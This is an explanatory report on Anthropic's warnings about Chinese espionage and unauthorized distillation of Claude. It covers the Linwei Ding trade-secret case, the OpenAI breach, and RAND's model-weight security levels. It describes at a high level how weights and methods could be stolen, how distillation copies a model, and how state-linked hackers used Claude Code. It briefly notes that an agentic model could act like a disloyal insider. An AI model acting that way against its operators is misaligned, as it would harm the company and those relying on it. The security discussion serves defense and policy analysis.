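# Anthropic's warnings about Chinese espionage and distillation of American AI models

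## What can be taken from an AI company, and what Anthropic has warned about

Anthropic, the American company that develops and sells the Claude AI models, has warned publicly since 2025 about two threats. The first is espionage by foreign states, above all China, that try to steal American AI laboratories' technical secrets. The second is unauthorized distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on text generated by another company's model without permission. Anthropic accuses seven Chinese developers of doing this with Claude. In April 2026, the White House accused China more broadly of stealing American laboratories' intellectual property on an industrial scale, as Freifeld (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. Critics in China's state press reply that Anthropic wants to hold back its competitors.

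A group of employees left OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic. Five years later, Anthropic's head of national security told a Senate subcommittee that the company had become the fourth-most valuable private company in the world (Chhabra, 2025, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*). Claude, Anthropic's AI model, answers questions, writes code and carries out longer tasks on a computer. Its strongest versions are frontier models, as the most capable AI models of their time are called.

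Many people use Claude through a chat window, but businesses mostly use it through an application programming interface, or API. A customer's program sends text to a server that runs Claude, the server returns a reply, and Anthropic charges for it. Anthropic counts suspicious activity in exchanges, each consisting of one request and its reply. The customer receives only text, and the model stays on servers that Anthropic or its cloud providers control.

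### Weights, secrets and outputs

A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone who has the file and enough suitable chips can run the model. Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023, estimated in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that the file for a leading model runs to several terabytes. To steal the weights, an outsider has to get into the systems that store them, or recruit someone who already has access, and then move all that data out. Toner considers this hard but possible. The thief then has the complete model without needing the expert team, the months of research or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into training it. The thief can also modify the model, for instance by removing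 its safeguards (the training and filters meant to stop it from helping with serious harm).

SecurityWeek pointed out in 2024 that a skilled intruder can copy a model's weights without altering the original. The owner may therefore not know that anyone else has them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but a theft could have gone undetected.

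Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods that make a model better or cheaper to train. They include the design of the model, the sequence of training steps, ways of selecting data, and knowledge of what does not work. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), from the RAND Corporation, an American research organization, draws on consultations with 20 experts and lists 44 ways of obtaining such secrets. Some secrets fill tens of thousands of lines of code. Others fit into a few sentences, and participants in the RAND workshop thought that even a very important one could escape through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. A company cannot confine these secrets to a few guarded servers, as it can its model weights, because they are spread across code, internal documents, chat messages and employees' memories. Access to any one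 of these may be enough to obtain a secret.

Someone who steals a method gains an ability, while the original owner keeps the knowledge but loses the advantage of being the only one to have it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Someone who had stolen the technique before its publication would not have obtained a model, but could have improved every later model of their own. The gain depends on having the chips, data and engineers to use the method, and it fades as others discover the same thing independently, sometimes within weeks. Methods can still be very valuable. The RAND researchers cite an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

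Someone can copy from Claude without a break-in by sending it a large number of requests, saving the replies and using them to train another model. Engineers call the first model the teacher and the second the student. This technique, known as distillation, is common and often legitimate. Toner notes that Google makes its smaller Gemini Flash models by distilling its larger ones. The conduct in dispute is distillation without the agreement of the teacher's owner, which Anthropic calls "illicit" and the White House calls "adversarial".

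Whoever distills Claude gets its replies as text and, after training on them, a student model with its own weights. Sources disagree somewhat about how close that comes to having Claude. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), a technical paper on guarding weights, warns that large-scale querying can gradually reproduce most of a model's behavior. Toner stresses that distillation cannot steal a whole model and is only one part of a longer training process, in which it lets a developer speed up or skip certain stages. Toner's description fits these cases better, since the accused companies build large models of their own and use Claude's replies as additional training material. Anthropic still has the model, the methods and usually a record of the exchanges. It may also have been paid for them, unless the accounts ran on stolen cards or access keys. If Anthropic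 loses anything, it is customers and some of its lead over competitors.

The categories overlap somewhat. Someone who steals weights can learn part of how the owner made them, and an outsider can sometimes infer a method from a model's visible behavior. The categories still differ greatly in practice, because even if Anthropic guarded its weights and staff perfectly, it would expose Claude's outputs every time it served a customer. Training datasets and chip designs are also worth stealing, and Toner counts both among the industry's exposed assets, but neither is central to Anthropic's warnings.

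### Three cases that test the distinction

An engineer who leaves one AI laboratory for another may remember how the old team prepared its training data. If that method is unpublished, the engineer takes an algorithmic secret to the new laboratory without hacking anything or removing a file. According to Toner, secrets often spread this way between companies and between countries. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat former employees as a source of leaks that even the least capable adversary can exploit. They count a transfer as unauthorized even if the person passing on the method was entitled to know it. In practice, it is hard to separate a remembered method from the general skill for which the new employer hired the engineer. If a Chinese laboratory turns out to use an American laboratory's unpublished method, a spy may have stolen it, a recruit may have brought it, or the Chinese laboratory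 may have discovered it independently.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues exclude general knowledge that is already public from their definition, so a rival who reads a published paper has taken nothing. The industry depends on a great deal of such knowledge. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, co-wrote the 2017 paper that set out reinforcement learning from human preferences. At the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he said that Anthropic had published all of its work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, so that others could benefit. A Chinese model may therefore resemble an American one in design because its developers read published research.

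The hardest case is a developer who buys logged Claude conversations from a reseller. Proxy services, known in the Chinese market as "transfer stations", pass requests to Claude through their own accounts and sell access to people who otherwise couldn't get it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes some that also save their customers' conversations, often without telling them, and sell the records. Anthropic reports that SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, bought such records from data vendors and used them for distillation.

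A buyer of this kind counts as a taker of outputs, because it holds Claude's text and uses it to make a student model. It can do this without ever sending Claude a request, opening a false account or accepting Anthropic's terms of service. (According to Anthropic, SenseTime both bought outputs and used Claude to write the software for its distillation work.) The purchase does not fit neatly within Anthropic's definition of illicit distillation as a covert, industrial-scale campaign to extract a model's capabilities, because the extraction was finished before the buyer became involved. It also makes any count based on Anthropic's server logs less reliable, because the logs record the reseller's traffic but not who later bought a copy or how many buyers there were.

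### The warnings in order

Amodei had discussed defenses against both distillation and espionage by 5 February 2025, in an interview with Schneider (2025) for *ChinaTalk*. The main statements since then are these:

- March 2025: Anthropic sends the White House policy recommendations that include government help with laboratory security and tighter controls on chip exports.
- 10 March 2025: Amodei tells the Council on Foreign Relations that Chinese industrial espionage threatens companies like Anthropic and that "there are $100 million secrets that are a few lines of code".
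- 23 February 2026: Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling Claude through fraudulent accounts.
- 10 June 2026: Anthropic makes the same accusation against the technology group Alibaba in a letter to two senators, which Freifeld reported two weeks later.
- September 2026: Anthropic names seven Chinese developers, adding Zhipu, Xiaomi and SenseTime to the earlier four.

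The two statements of March 2025 were about suspected theft of secrets by a state. Amodei described no incident and said only that people were surely trying to steal such secrets and "may be succeeding". The three statements of 2026 are about model outputs, and in them Anthropic names companies, dates and numbers of exchanges. None of the 2026 accusations depends on a theft of weights. Proof that a Chinese company distilled Claude would not show that Chinese intelligence had stolen a training method, or that the state had ordered the distillation.

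### Anthropic's interests

Anthropic sells the models that it says others are copying, and a cheaper model trained on Claude's replies competes for the same customers. In June 2026, the month of its letter about Alibaba, Anthropic announced that it had confidentially filed a draft registration for an initial public offering. Its commercial incentives to warn about copying are mixed. By blaming copying for a rival's progress, Anthropic protects its reputation for being ahead, but it also tells prospective investors that competitors can reproduce part of what they would be paying for.

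Anthropic also has a policy interest in export controls, the US rules that restrict sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China on the reasoning that a country short of chips will struggle to train and run frontier models. Lohn (2026) told a US government commission that smugglers were still bringing chips into China despite the controls, while Beijing favored domestic suppliers even if that meant shortages. The rules also do not cover unauthorized distillation, as Osmonbekov (2026) reported in Fortune, because they were written for hardware and a distiller needs only Claude's text.

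Anthropic has long wanted these controls tightened, and in March 2025 Amodei called them the most important policy for American national security. Anthropic argues that much of China's rapid progress comes from American models and is wrongly taken as a sign that the controls have failed. It supported the controls before it made its distillation accusations public, so it did not adopt the policy to suit them, but its case for tighter controls benefits if officials accept this explanation. Freifeld reported that the Commerce Department also restricted Anthropic's own newest models, Mythos and Fable, on 12 June 2026, for fear that military intelligence users in China and elsewhere would use them. Anthropic responded by disabling both worldwide, though by September it again described Fable as generally accessible.

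Anthropic does not offer Claude in China or to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, citing national security. A Chinese developer who uses Claude for any purpose therefore breaks Anthropic's rules, and has no ordinary way to buy permission. So disguised access alone is weak evidence of distillation. For example, one China-based studio that Anthropic caught using resellers was running fake personas on dating apps.

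Chinese critics see the accusations as commercial strategy. In June 2026, the Global Times, a state newspaper, published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), which quoted Tian Feng describing the accusations as an attempt to "kick away the ladder" behind the leader in AI. Tian is a former dean of the research institute at SenseTime, a company that was on Anthropic's list three months later.

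## Algorithmic secrets and the evidence of espionage

Anthropic's warning about spies is older than the accusations that Tian was answering, and the company has published much less to support it. Amodei gave the warning in a few sentences at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, after the Council's president, Michael Froman, asked what Anthropic wanted from the new administration's AI policy. He named three security measures: export controls, a government body that tests models for national security risks, and more help in protecting companies like Anthropic from industrial espionage. He said that China was known for such espionage on a large scale, and that spies might already be stealing $100 million secrets that were only a few lines long.

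Anthropic has said little in public about this since. Its most prominent later statement on Chinese spying, in November 2025, reported that a group the company judged with high confidence to be state-sponsored had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to attack about thirty organizations around the world and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic did not report losing any secrets of its own in that campaign.

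The argument behind Amodei's request is that the government should share the work of protecting AI training methods because a rival state's gain would hurt the whole country. A training method can be worth a great deal of money and still be short enough to memorize. Foreign states want such methods, and their intelligence services can hack, bribe and recruit to get them. A private company has no spies or police powers, so it cannot hold off a state that makes it a priority. The argument can hold even if no state has yet stolen an American AI method, as long as there is a realistic chance of theft and the loss would be large enough.

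### What a few lines of code can be worth

Suppose a laboratory plans to spend $1 billion on computing for a training run, and an engineer there finds a method that gives 1.5 times the result per unit of computing. The laboratory can then get the planned result for $1 billion divided by 1.5, or about $667 million, which saves about $333 million. In general, a method that multiplies efficiency by *k* saves a share of the budget equal to 1 − 1/*k*.

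Amodei calls such a factor a compute multiplier. In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he wrote that frontier companies often find multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes find one of about 2, and once in a while find one of about 10. On a $1 billion training run, these would save roughly $167 million, $500 million and $900 million. A multiplier of 1.11 would save $100 million. The figure Amodei gave the Council is therefore believable for any company that trains at this scale, which he said the industry was then reaching.

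A developer that stole the same method and had a budget of $100 million would save only $33 million. If the developer is short of chips rather than money, as export controls are meant to ensure, a multiplier of 1.5 is equivalent to having 50% more chips, which it may have no legal way to buy. It also skips the failed experiments that led to the discovery. But a method developed for one company's models and hardware may work less well on another's.

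The advantage also shrinks quickly. Amodei told the Council that the cost of reaching a given level of model intelligence was falling about fourfold a year. At that pace, the field gains a factor of 1.5 in about three and a half months. At the slower rate cited by the RAND researchers, a halving every eight months, the same gain takes nearly five months. Stealing one method of this size would therefore move a thief forward by a few months. A spy who stayed and passed on each new method as it appeared would be far more valuable than any single stolen file.

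### Linwei Ding and Google's supercomputers

The best-documented theft of AI secrets took place at Google. Linwei Ding, a software engineer born in China, joined the company in 2019 and worked on the data centers where it trains large models. These models are too big for one chip, so engineers link thousands of chips to work as a single machine. Google uses both Nvidia's chips and its own, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). Ding's job gave him access to internal documents on both, according to The Wire China, a magazine that published a long account of his trial.

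Ding copied text and screenshots from Google's internal network into the notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. He uploaded 129 files on 21 May 2022 and more in each of the next two months, bringing the total to nearly 600. By spring 2023 he had transferred 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages, according to the government's count in Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.

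Prosecutors identified 105 trade secrets in this material. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* lists the design of Google's TPU and GPU systems, the software that lets the chips communicate, the software that coordinates thousands of them, and a custom network card. The list includes no model weights and no method for training a language model. Ding took thousands of pages of plans for the hardware and software Google uses to train its models, so the case is a poor example of the kind of secret Amodei described, which is only a few lines long.

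Ding was looking for work in China when the uploads began. By early 2022 a recruiter had put him in touch with six Chinese companies, and in June Rongshu, a Beijing start-up, offered to make him its chief technology officer for 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) a month. In August its chairman, Yuan Ye, asked him to tell the company's engineers about Google's internal document library. Ding suggested waiting until he was back in China. When Yuan asked whether there were confidentiality requirements, Ding, who had already uploaded hundreds of the documents, said they covered the documents but not the knowledge of someone who had left the job.

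Ding left Rongshu in April 2023 and set up a company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, while still employed by Google. To get into MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up incubator, he listed a Google vice president who had never met him as a reference. Prosecutors said that Ding had created the man's email address. In November 2023 he told investors in Beijing that fewer than ten people in the world could build a computing platform of tens of thousands of chips, and that he was one of them. In his slides, he proposed replicating Google's platform, upgrading it and adapting it to Chinese conditions.

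Google took more than eighteen months to notice the uploads. In early December 2023 its security staff found 66 files that Ding had uploaded. An investigator called Ding, who denied having another job and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential documents. The investigator then closed the case. That month Ding downloaded the stolen files to his own computer. On 29 December someone tipped off Google about the presentation in Beijing. Investigators then went through his laptop's activity logs and found hundreds of uploads, many with file names that matched internal code names for Google's most advanced chips. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024.

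A San Francisco jury convicted Ding two years later, on 29 January 2026, of seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The jury deliberated for three hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). His lawyers had argued that the documents were not legally trade secrets, because more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of them and the company labeled confidential material inconsistently. They also told the jury that he had never used, transferred or tried to sell the files. According to The Wire China, prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had forwarded the secrets to anyone or opened the notes after uploading them to his personal account. They argued instead that the documents would have let him skip much of the work of designing an AI supercomputer.

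### A private venture or a foreign state

The jury convicted Ding of two separate crimes under American law, theft of trade secrets and economic espionage. Theft of trade secrets need not involve a foreign government and carries up to 10 years in prison per count. Economic espionage carries up to 15 years per count and requires that the thief intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government or a body it controls. That government need not have ordered the theft. Ding argued before the trial that he could not be a spy without a state behind him, but Judge Vince Chhabria rejected this because the statute does not require one, Courthouse News reported.

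The prosecution had some evidence for a link to the Chinese state. Ding applied in late 2023 to a government-sponsored talent program in Shanghai and wrote in his application that he planned to help China reach an international level in computing infrastructure. He told the head of MiraclePlus that Lingang Group, a state-owned enterprise in Shanghai, would co-invest 10 million yuan in his start-up if MiraclePlus's head took part. His list of prospective customers included the state-owned supercomputer maker Sugon and a think tank under China's industry ministry. After the verdict, Roman Rozhavsky, an assistant director of the FBI, said that Ding had stolen the secrets "on behalf of China's government".

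Chhabria did not think the evidence went that far. At a hearing in June 2026, he noted that prosecutors had told the jury Ding stole the secrets between May 2022 and April 2023, but the evidence that he wanted to work with Chinese state bodies came from September and October 2023. The government argued that Ding might have planned from the start to make his company succeed through such partnerships, and that his download of the files in December 2023, when the plans were plain, was part of the same continuing crime. Chhabria replied that prosecutors had never presented the download to the jury as a theft. Ding's lawyer said that a few sentences at trial could have fixed the problem.

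On 20 August 2026, Judge Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts and let the seven theft convictions stand (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Beyond the dates, he found no evidence at trial that Ding's colleagues in China belonged to the government, or that Ding meant to give anyone in the government the secrets. By the last months of 2023, Chhabria wrote, Ding had only "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government" (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that he called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". A judge may overturn a jury's verdict in this way only if no reasonable jury could have reached it on the evidence, and Chhabria called this a rare case (Miller,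 *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage after US jury conviction*, 2026).

On 1 September, Ding was sentenced to one year less a day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. He must also pay a fine and nearly $190,000 in restitution for Google's losses. The fine was $2,500 according to Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, but $25,000 according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). Neither the restitution nor the fine indicates what the designs would have been worth to a competitor. Anthony Levandowski, who took secrets of Google's self-driving car program and later worked for Uber, received a longer sentence of 18 months in a case that involved no foreign country, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive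 Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*.

The Justice Department is appealing the acquittal, and Ding is appealing his theft conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. On 19 October 2026 the State Department imposed sanctions on Ding's company, Zhisuan, the incubator MiraclePlus and three entities linked to MiraclePlus. It declared that Zhisuan had knowingly engaged in or benefited from a significant theft of American trade secrets, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The department can make such a finding without a jury, and it did not find that Ding acted for the Chinese government.

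The strongest public case shows that one insider could take thousands of pages of AI secrets from a very large, well-equipped company without being noticed for a year and a half. As it now stands in the courts, the case does not show espionage for China, even though the statute requires less than most people mean by "espionage". The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* bases the distinction on the recipient, since a commercial company in China is not the Chinese government. Stolen secrets may still reach the government, because a start-up with state investors and state customers may pass on what it knows, and China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organizations to assist the intelligence services. That possibility is a reason to worry about private theft, but it is not evidence that a transfer took place here.

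In other industries, American prosecutors have proved a state connection. In 2021 an Ohio jury convicted Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, of trying to steal jet-engine technology from GE Aviation and other companies. Xu had invited the companies' engineers to give talks in China. In 2014 a California jury convicted the businessman Walter Liew of economic espionage for selling DuPont's process for making a white pigment to companies controlled by the Chinese state. These verdicts support the premise that Chinese state bodies seek American industrial secrets. The government has had more trouble prosecuting the buyers. In July 2026 the Justice Department dropped its 15-year-old case against Pangang Group, the state-owned enterprise in the pigment case, and it cannot bring the charges again, as the law firm Sidley reported in *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage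 Case*.

### OpenAI's forum, students and intelligence reports

The incident closest to the theft that Amodei feared happened at OpenAI. In July 2024 The New York Times reported that a hacker had entered the company's internal messaging systems in early 2023 and taken details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their latest work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models.

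OpenAI's executives told employees and the board about the breach in April 2023, but did not tell the public or the FBI. They did not consider it a threat to national security because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who then worked at OpenAI, sent the board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to keep China and other adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI later dismissed him, for reasons the two sides dispute. Neither the memo nor the newspaper's report linked the hacker to China. But the conclusion that the hacker was a private individual is OpenAI's own, and no outside investigator is known to have checked it.

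Reports of approaches to researchers and students are weaker evidence. In May 2025 The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, reported that a man calling himself Charles Chen had posed as a Stanford student online and contacted several students there, nearly all of them women who studied China. He encouraged one student to visit Beijing and offered to pay. Experts the student consulted thought he probably worked for the Ministry of State Security. The newspaper also quoted people at the university, most of them anonymously, who said that China gathers information on research there, including work on AI. Outsiders cannot check these accounts, and the approach the newspaper described in most detail was to a student of Chinese politics and society rather than to anyone with access to an AI laboratory's secrets.

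Ding's recruitment shows how ordinary such an approach can look. His recruiter wrote to him on WeChat, a Chinese messaging service, sent his résumé to several employers and relayed their polite rejections. One company thought he had too little experience with GPUs, and another wondered whether a Google engineer would adapt, since Google builds so many of its own tools. A state seeking secrets could use the same channel, and the engineer might not be able to tell.

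American intelligence agencies are more confident. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates them, wrote in its 2025 *Annual Threat Assessment* that China almost certainly has a national strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. It listed intellectual property theft, hacking and talent recruitment among the ways China advances its technology. The agencies may know of cases they cannot publish, so their judgment deserves weight on whether China tries to steal AI secrets. However, the unclassified text identifies no secret that China obtained from an AI laboratory, and readers cannot check its sources. The Ding case is another reason to be careful with official language, since the claim Rozhavsky emphasized most was the one the judge found unproven.

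No public indictment, lawsuit or company statement describes a state stealing Anthropic's own algorithmic secrets. Anthropic's closest connection to the Ding case is that it rents TPUs from Google. MiraclePlus also listed Anthropic among the users of the platform that Ding said he had built. Amodei did not say whether his suspicion that spies are at work inside or around his company rests on incidents that Anthropic has kept private or on general reasoning about what China would want.

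### How secrets spread without spies

If most secrets become public within months, governments might gain little by guarding them. Researchers publish papers, talk to friends at other companies and change jobs. The rivals they join may be American. In August 2025, for example, Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, accusing him of copying confidential files before taking a job at OpenAI. Better protection against Chinese intelligence would not have prevented the alleged loss.

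Fast diffusion makes stealing a method less valuable, but the theft can still save a competitor money if it happens before a large training run. In the example of the $1 billion run, a competitor who learns the method a week before starting saves the full $333 million, while one who reads about it a month after finishing saves nothing on that run. When a field cuts its costs by a factor of four each year, secrets are short-lived, but a lead of a few months is worth more. Fast diffusion is a reason not to spend heavily on protecting methods that many laboratories are about to find independently. It is a weaker reason when the discovery is large and surprising, because others may take a year or more to repeat it.

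Chinese laboratories also produce advances that they could hardly have stolen, because they were the first to publish them. In 2024 DeepSeek published multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs while generating text, and group relative policy optimization, a reinforcement learning method that needs less computing power and that researchers elsewhere soon adopted. China's commerce ministry said in October 2026 that the country's achievements in AI came from long-term research and investment and had "nothing to do with" theft of trade secrets. The ministry was responding to sanctions and had an interest in denying theft, but Amodei had already made a similar point about DeepSeek. He told the Council that its model was an expected point on the industry's falling cost curve. He also said, without attributing it to spying, that a Chinese company could for the first time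 produce the same kind of engineering innovations as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

DeepSeek's record shows that the quality of a Chinese model is not enough to prove the theft of American methods, though theft remains possible. A laboratory with excellent engineers is also the one best able to use a stolen idea, since it has the chips and the experience to test it quickly. Ding was poorly placed to use his fourteen thousand pages about Google's supercomputers, which would have been more useful to a company that already knew how to build one. A venture capital firm declined to fund his earlier project at Rongshu because the pitch left too many technical points unexplained, and Zhisuan had two full-time employees and a part-timer.

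### What silence can prove

Defenders of Amodei's warning can reasonably say that the lack of known cases means little, because spies who succeed leave no public record. Google, with one of the strongest security teams in the industry, closed its inquiry into Ding and reopened it only because of a tip. OpenAI's breach stayed out of the news for more than a year. Copying a few lines of code leaves far less trace than copying 14,000 pages, and someone who remembers the lines need not copy anything.

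Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that China has stolen an important method from an American laboratory, and a 20 percent chance that such a theft would become public within two years. If two years pass without any news of a theft, the observer should lower the first probability to about 44 percent. If the chance of a theft becoming public were 80 percent, the observer should lower it to about 17 percent. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the true rate of detection. If that rate is low, the lack of news is only weak evidence against the warning, but it still gives an observer who began with a low probability no reason to raise it.

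"They may be succeeding" is therefore a reasonable way to express uncertainty, but it is a poor basis for claims about how much of Chinese laboratories' progress came from American secrets. Laboratories and the government could provide better evidence. OpenAI could have reported its breach to the FBI at the time, and intelligence agencies could publish more about the methods used in past attempts without naming their sources.

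### The cost of suspicion

Officials have already harmed people by acting on suspicions they could not prove. The Justice Department began its China Initiative in November 2018 to prosecute economic espionage and trade secret theft for China. Many of its cases against academics were instead about other conduct, such as failing to disclose Chinese funding or a position at a Chinese institution on a grant application. MIT Technology Review examined 77 cases in 2021 and found that nearly 90 percent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage and only about a quarter had been convicted.

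Anming Hu, an engineering professor at the University of Tennessee, lost his job and spent more than a year under house arrest before a judge acquitted him in September 2021. Prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, a professor at MIT, in January 2022, a year after his arrest. The Biden administration ended the China Initiative the following month. *Caught in the Crossfire*, a 2023 paper by Yu Xie and colleagues, reported the results of a survey of about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities. It found that 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country.

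Ding's case was different because he did take the documents, and he hid his work for Chinese companies from Google for more than a year. Concerns about unequal treatment still arose in court. In April 2025, Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. But he let the charges go to trial. In June 2026, he rejected Ding's claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent, Law360 also reported. The prosecutor Casey Boome had told the jury that it was not a crime to start a business in China or to want China to succeed, but that it was a crime to take technology that belonged to someone else.

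Suspicion of Chinese researchers is a practical problem for AI laboratories as well as a moral one. MacroPolo, a research group that tracked where AI researchers study and work, found that 38 percent of leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than had earned it in the United States. If suspicion drives some of them away, they take their knowledge with them, and a Chinese laboratory may well hire them. Yao Shunyu, who left Anthropic for Google DeepMind in 2025, wrote that disagreement with Anthropic's statements about China accounted for about 40 percent of the decision.

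A laboratory can reduce this harm by limiting each employee's access to what the job requires and by watching for unusual copying, whoever does it. Such rules would have caught Ding earlier than a check on his nationality, which Google knew when it hired him. But they slow research, because people cannot easily improve work they cannot see, and they do little to stop a researcher from leaving with a method memorized. A government that helps with security will also want to vet staff, and vetting by national origin or family ties abroad would repeat the pattern that made the China Initiative notorious.

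## The government help Anthropic has asked for with lab security

On 6 March 2025, four days before Amodei spoke to the Council, Anthropic (2025) sent a submission to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which was collecting proposals for a national AI plan. The submission included requests for eight measures to protect American laboratories. Anthropic argued that single AI systems were already worth billions of dollars, and that export controls made them more tempting to steal because a country that cannot buy the chips to train a frontier model gains more by taking a finished one. It warned that the theft of even one model could badly damage the whole system of controls.

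A thief would still need chips to run a stolen model for large numbers of users, which would limit the damage. In the same submission, Anthropic asked the government to stop sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. The H20 is weaker than the best chips at training models but very good at running them.

### The eight requests

Anthropic wanted classified and unclassified channels through which laboratories and intelligence agencies could warn each other of threats, similar to the information-sharing centers that banks and power companies use. A laboratory sees only the attacks on its own systems and often cannot tell who is behind them. An agency watching a foreign hacking group may know the group's next target but be unable to say so without revealing how it knows. The agencies would have to declassify some information, and the laboratories would have to report what they see, including foreign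 users' misuse of their models. Such a channel might have helped OpenAI in 2023, when its executives decided without asking the FBI that the hacker in their messaging system was a private individual.

Anthropic also asked for faster security clearances, because only people with clearances can receive classified warnings. The government would have to prioritize AI company staff for background investigations, and the companies would need secure rooms and employees willing to undergo the checks. People who are not US citizens generally cannot get a clearance, so a laboratory with many foreign researchers could share the warnings with only some of its staff.

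Anthropic asked for regular cooperation between AI companies and the intelligence agencies of the United States and its Five Eyes partners (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) to monitor what adversaries' AI can do. It also wanted the agencies to make foreign AI development a top priority, both to give early warning and to support export controls. Better intelligence could show whether Chinese laboratories are using stolen methods, which public evidence has not settled. Gathering it would take analysts away from other subjects, and the companies would have to lend engineers who can interpret the findings. The aim of supporting export controls is a weakness, because agencies that collect intelligence to support a policy may find it harder to report that the policy is failing.

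Anthropic sent its technical requests to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that writes many of the security standards American companies follow. It asked for cyber and physical security standards specific to the clusters of chips that train and run AI models, and for standards for confidential computing. A computer normally must decrypt data to work on it, so a model's weights are readable in memory while the model runs, and someone who controls the machine may be able to copy them. Confidential computing keeps the data encrypted outside a protected part of the hardware, which receives the key only after proving that it is running approved software. NIST would have to define adequate protection, and AI companies would have to buy suitable chips and accept some loss of speed or convenience.

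Anthropic also proposed rewarding good security through federal purchasing, and asked the Department of Energy and the Director of National Intelligence to study what further protection highly agentic models might need. Such models carry out long tasks on their own, and one with access to a company's systems could do the same kinds of damage as a disloyal employee. The proposals on the list would oblige a laboratory to improve its security only if it wanted to sell to the government.

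Anthropic's requests have changed over time. In 2023 it published a post on the security of frontier models. Anthropic's *Security controls including securing model weights* says this work aimed to encourage discussion of how all laboratories can deploy models securely and to recommend regulation that promotes strong cybersecurity. The government was mainly a regulator there, whereas in the 2025 submission it was a partner that supplies intelligence. By June 2026 the company was also proposing legal definitions. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) classed any unauthorized removal of a covered model's weights as a "critical safety incident". California's AI safety law, SB 53, uses the same term but counts stolen weights only if the theft leads to death or injury.

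### How strong an attacker a laboratory can stop

A lab that is safe from criminals may still be vulnerable to an intelligence service. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND identified 38 ways to steal weights and divided attackers into five groups by the people, time and money they can put into one operation. They also defined five security levels, each of which should probably stop the matching group and all weaker ones.

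| Level | Attack it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Opportunistic attempts by professionals | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
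| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The espionage Amodei described belongs at SL4 or SL5, depending on how much China wants a particular secret. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later extended the scale to algorithmic secrets.

Anthropic first applied its own standard, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The company said the new protections included limits on outgoing data, control over the software on employees' computers and a two-person rule for sensitive access. Limiting outgoing data works because model weights are large. A thief with a connection of one gigabit per second could copy a four-terabyte model in about nine hours. Capping outgoing traffic at ten megabits per second would increase that to 37 days, giving the security team time to notice. The cap would not protect a training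 method that fits into a few sentences, which could be sent almost instantly at either speed.

A company has to rely on limiting who knows secrets of that kind. Anthropic's policy page still lists the controls the company planned in October 2024 (Anthropic, 2026). They include separate permissions for each role to see training techniques, as well as decoy files that look like model weights and are meant to expose intruders.

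### Who is outside the standard

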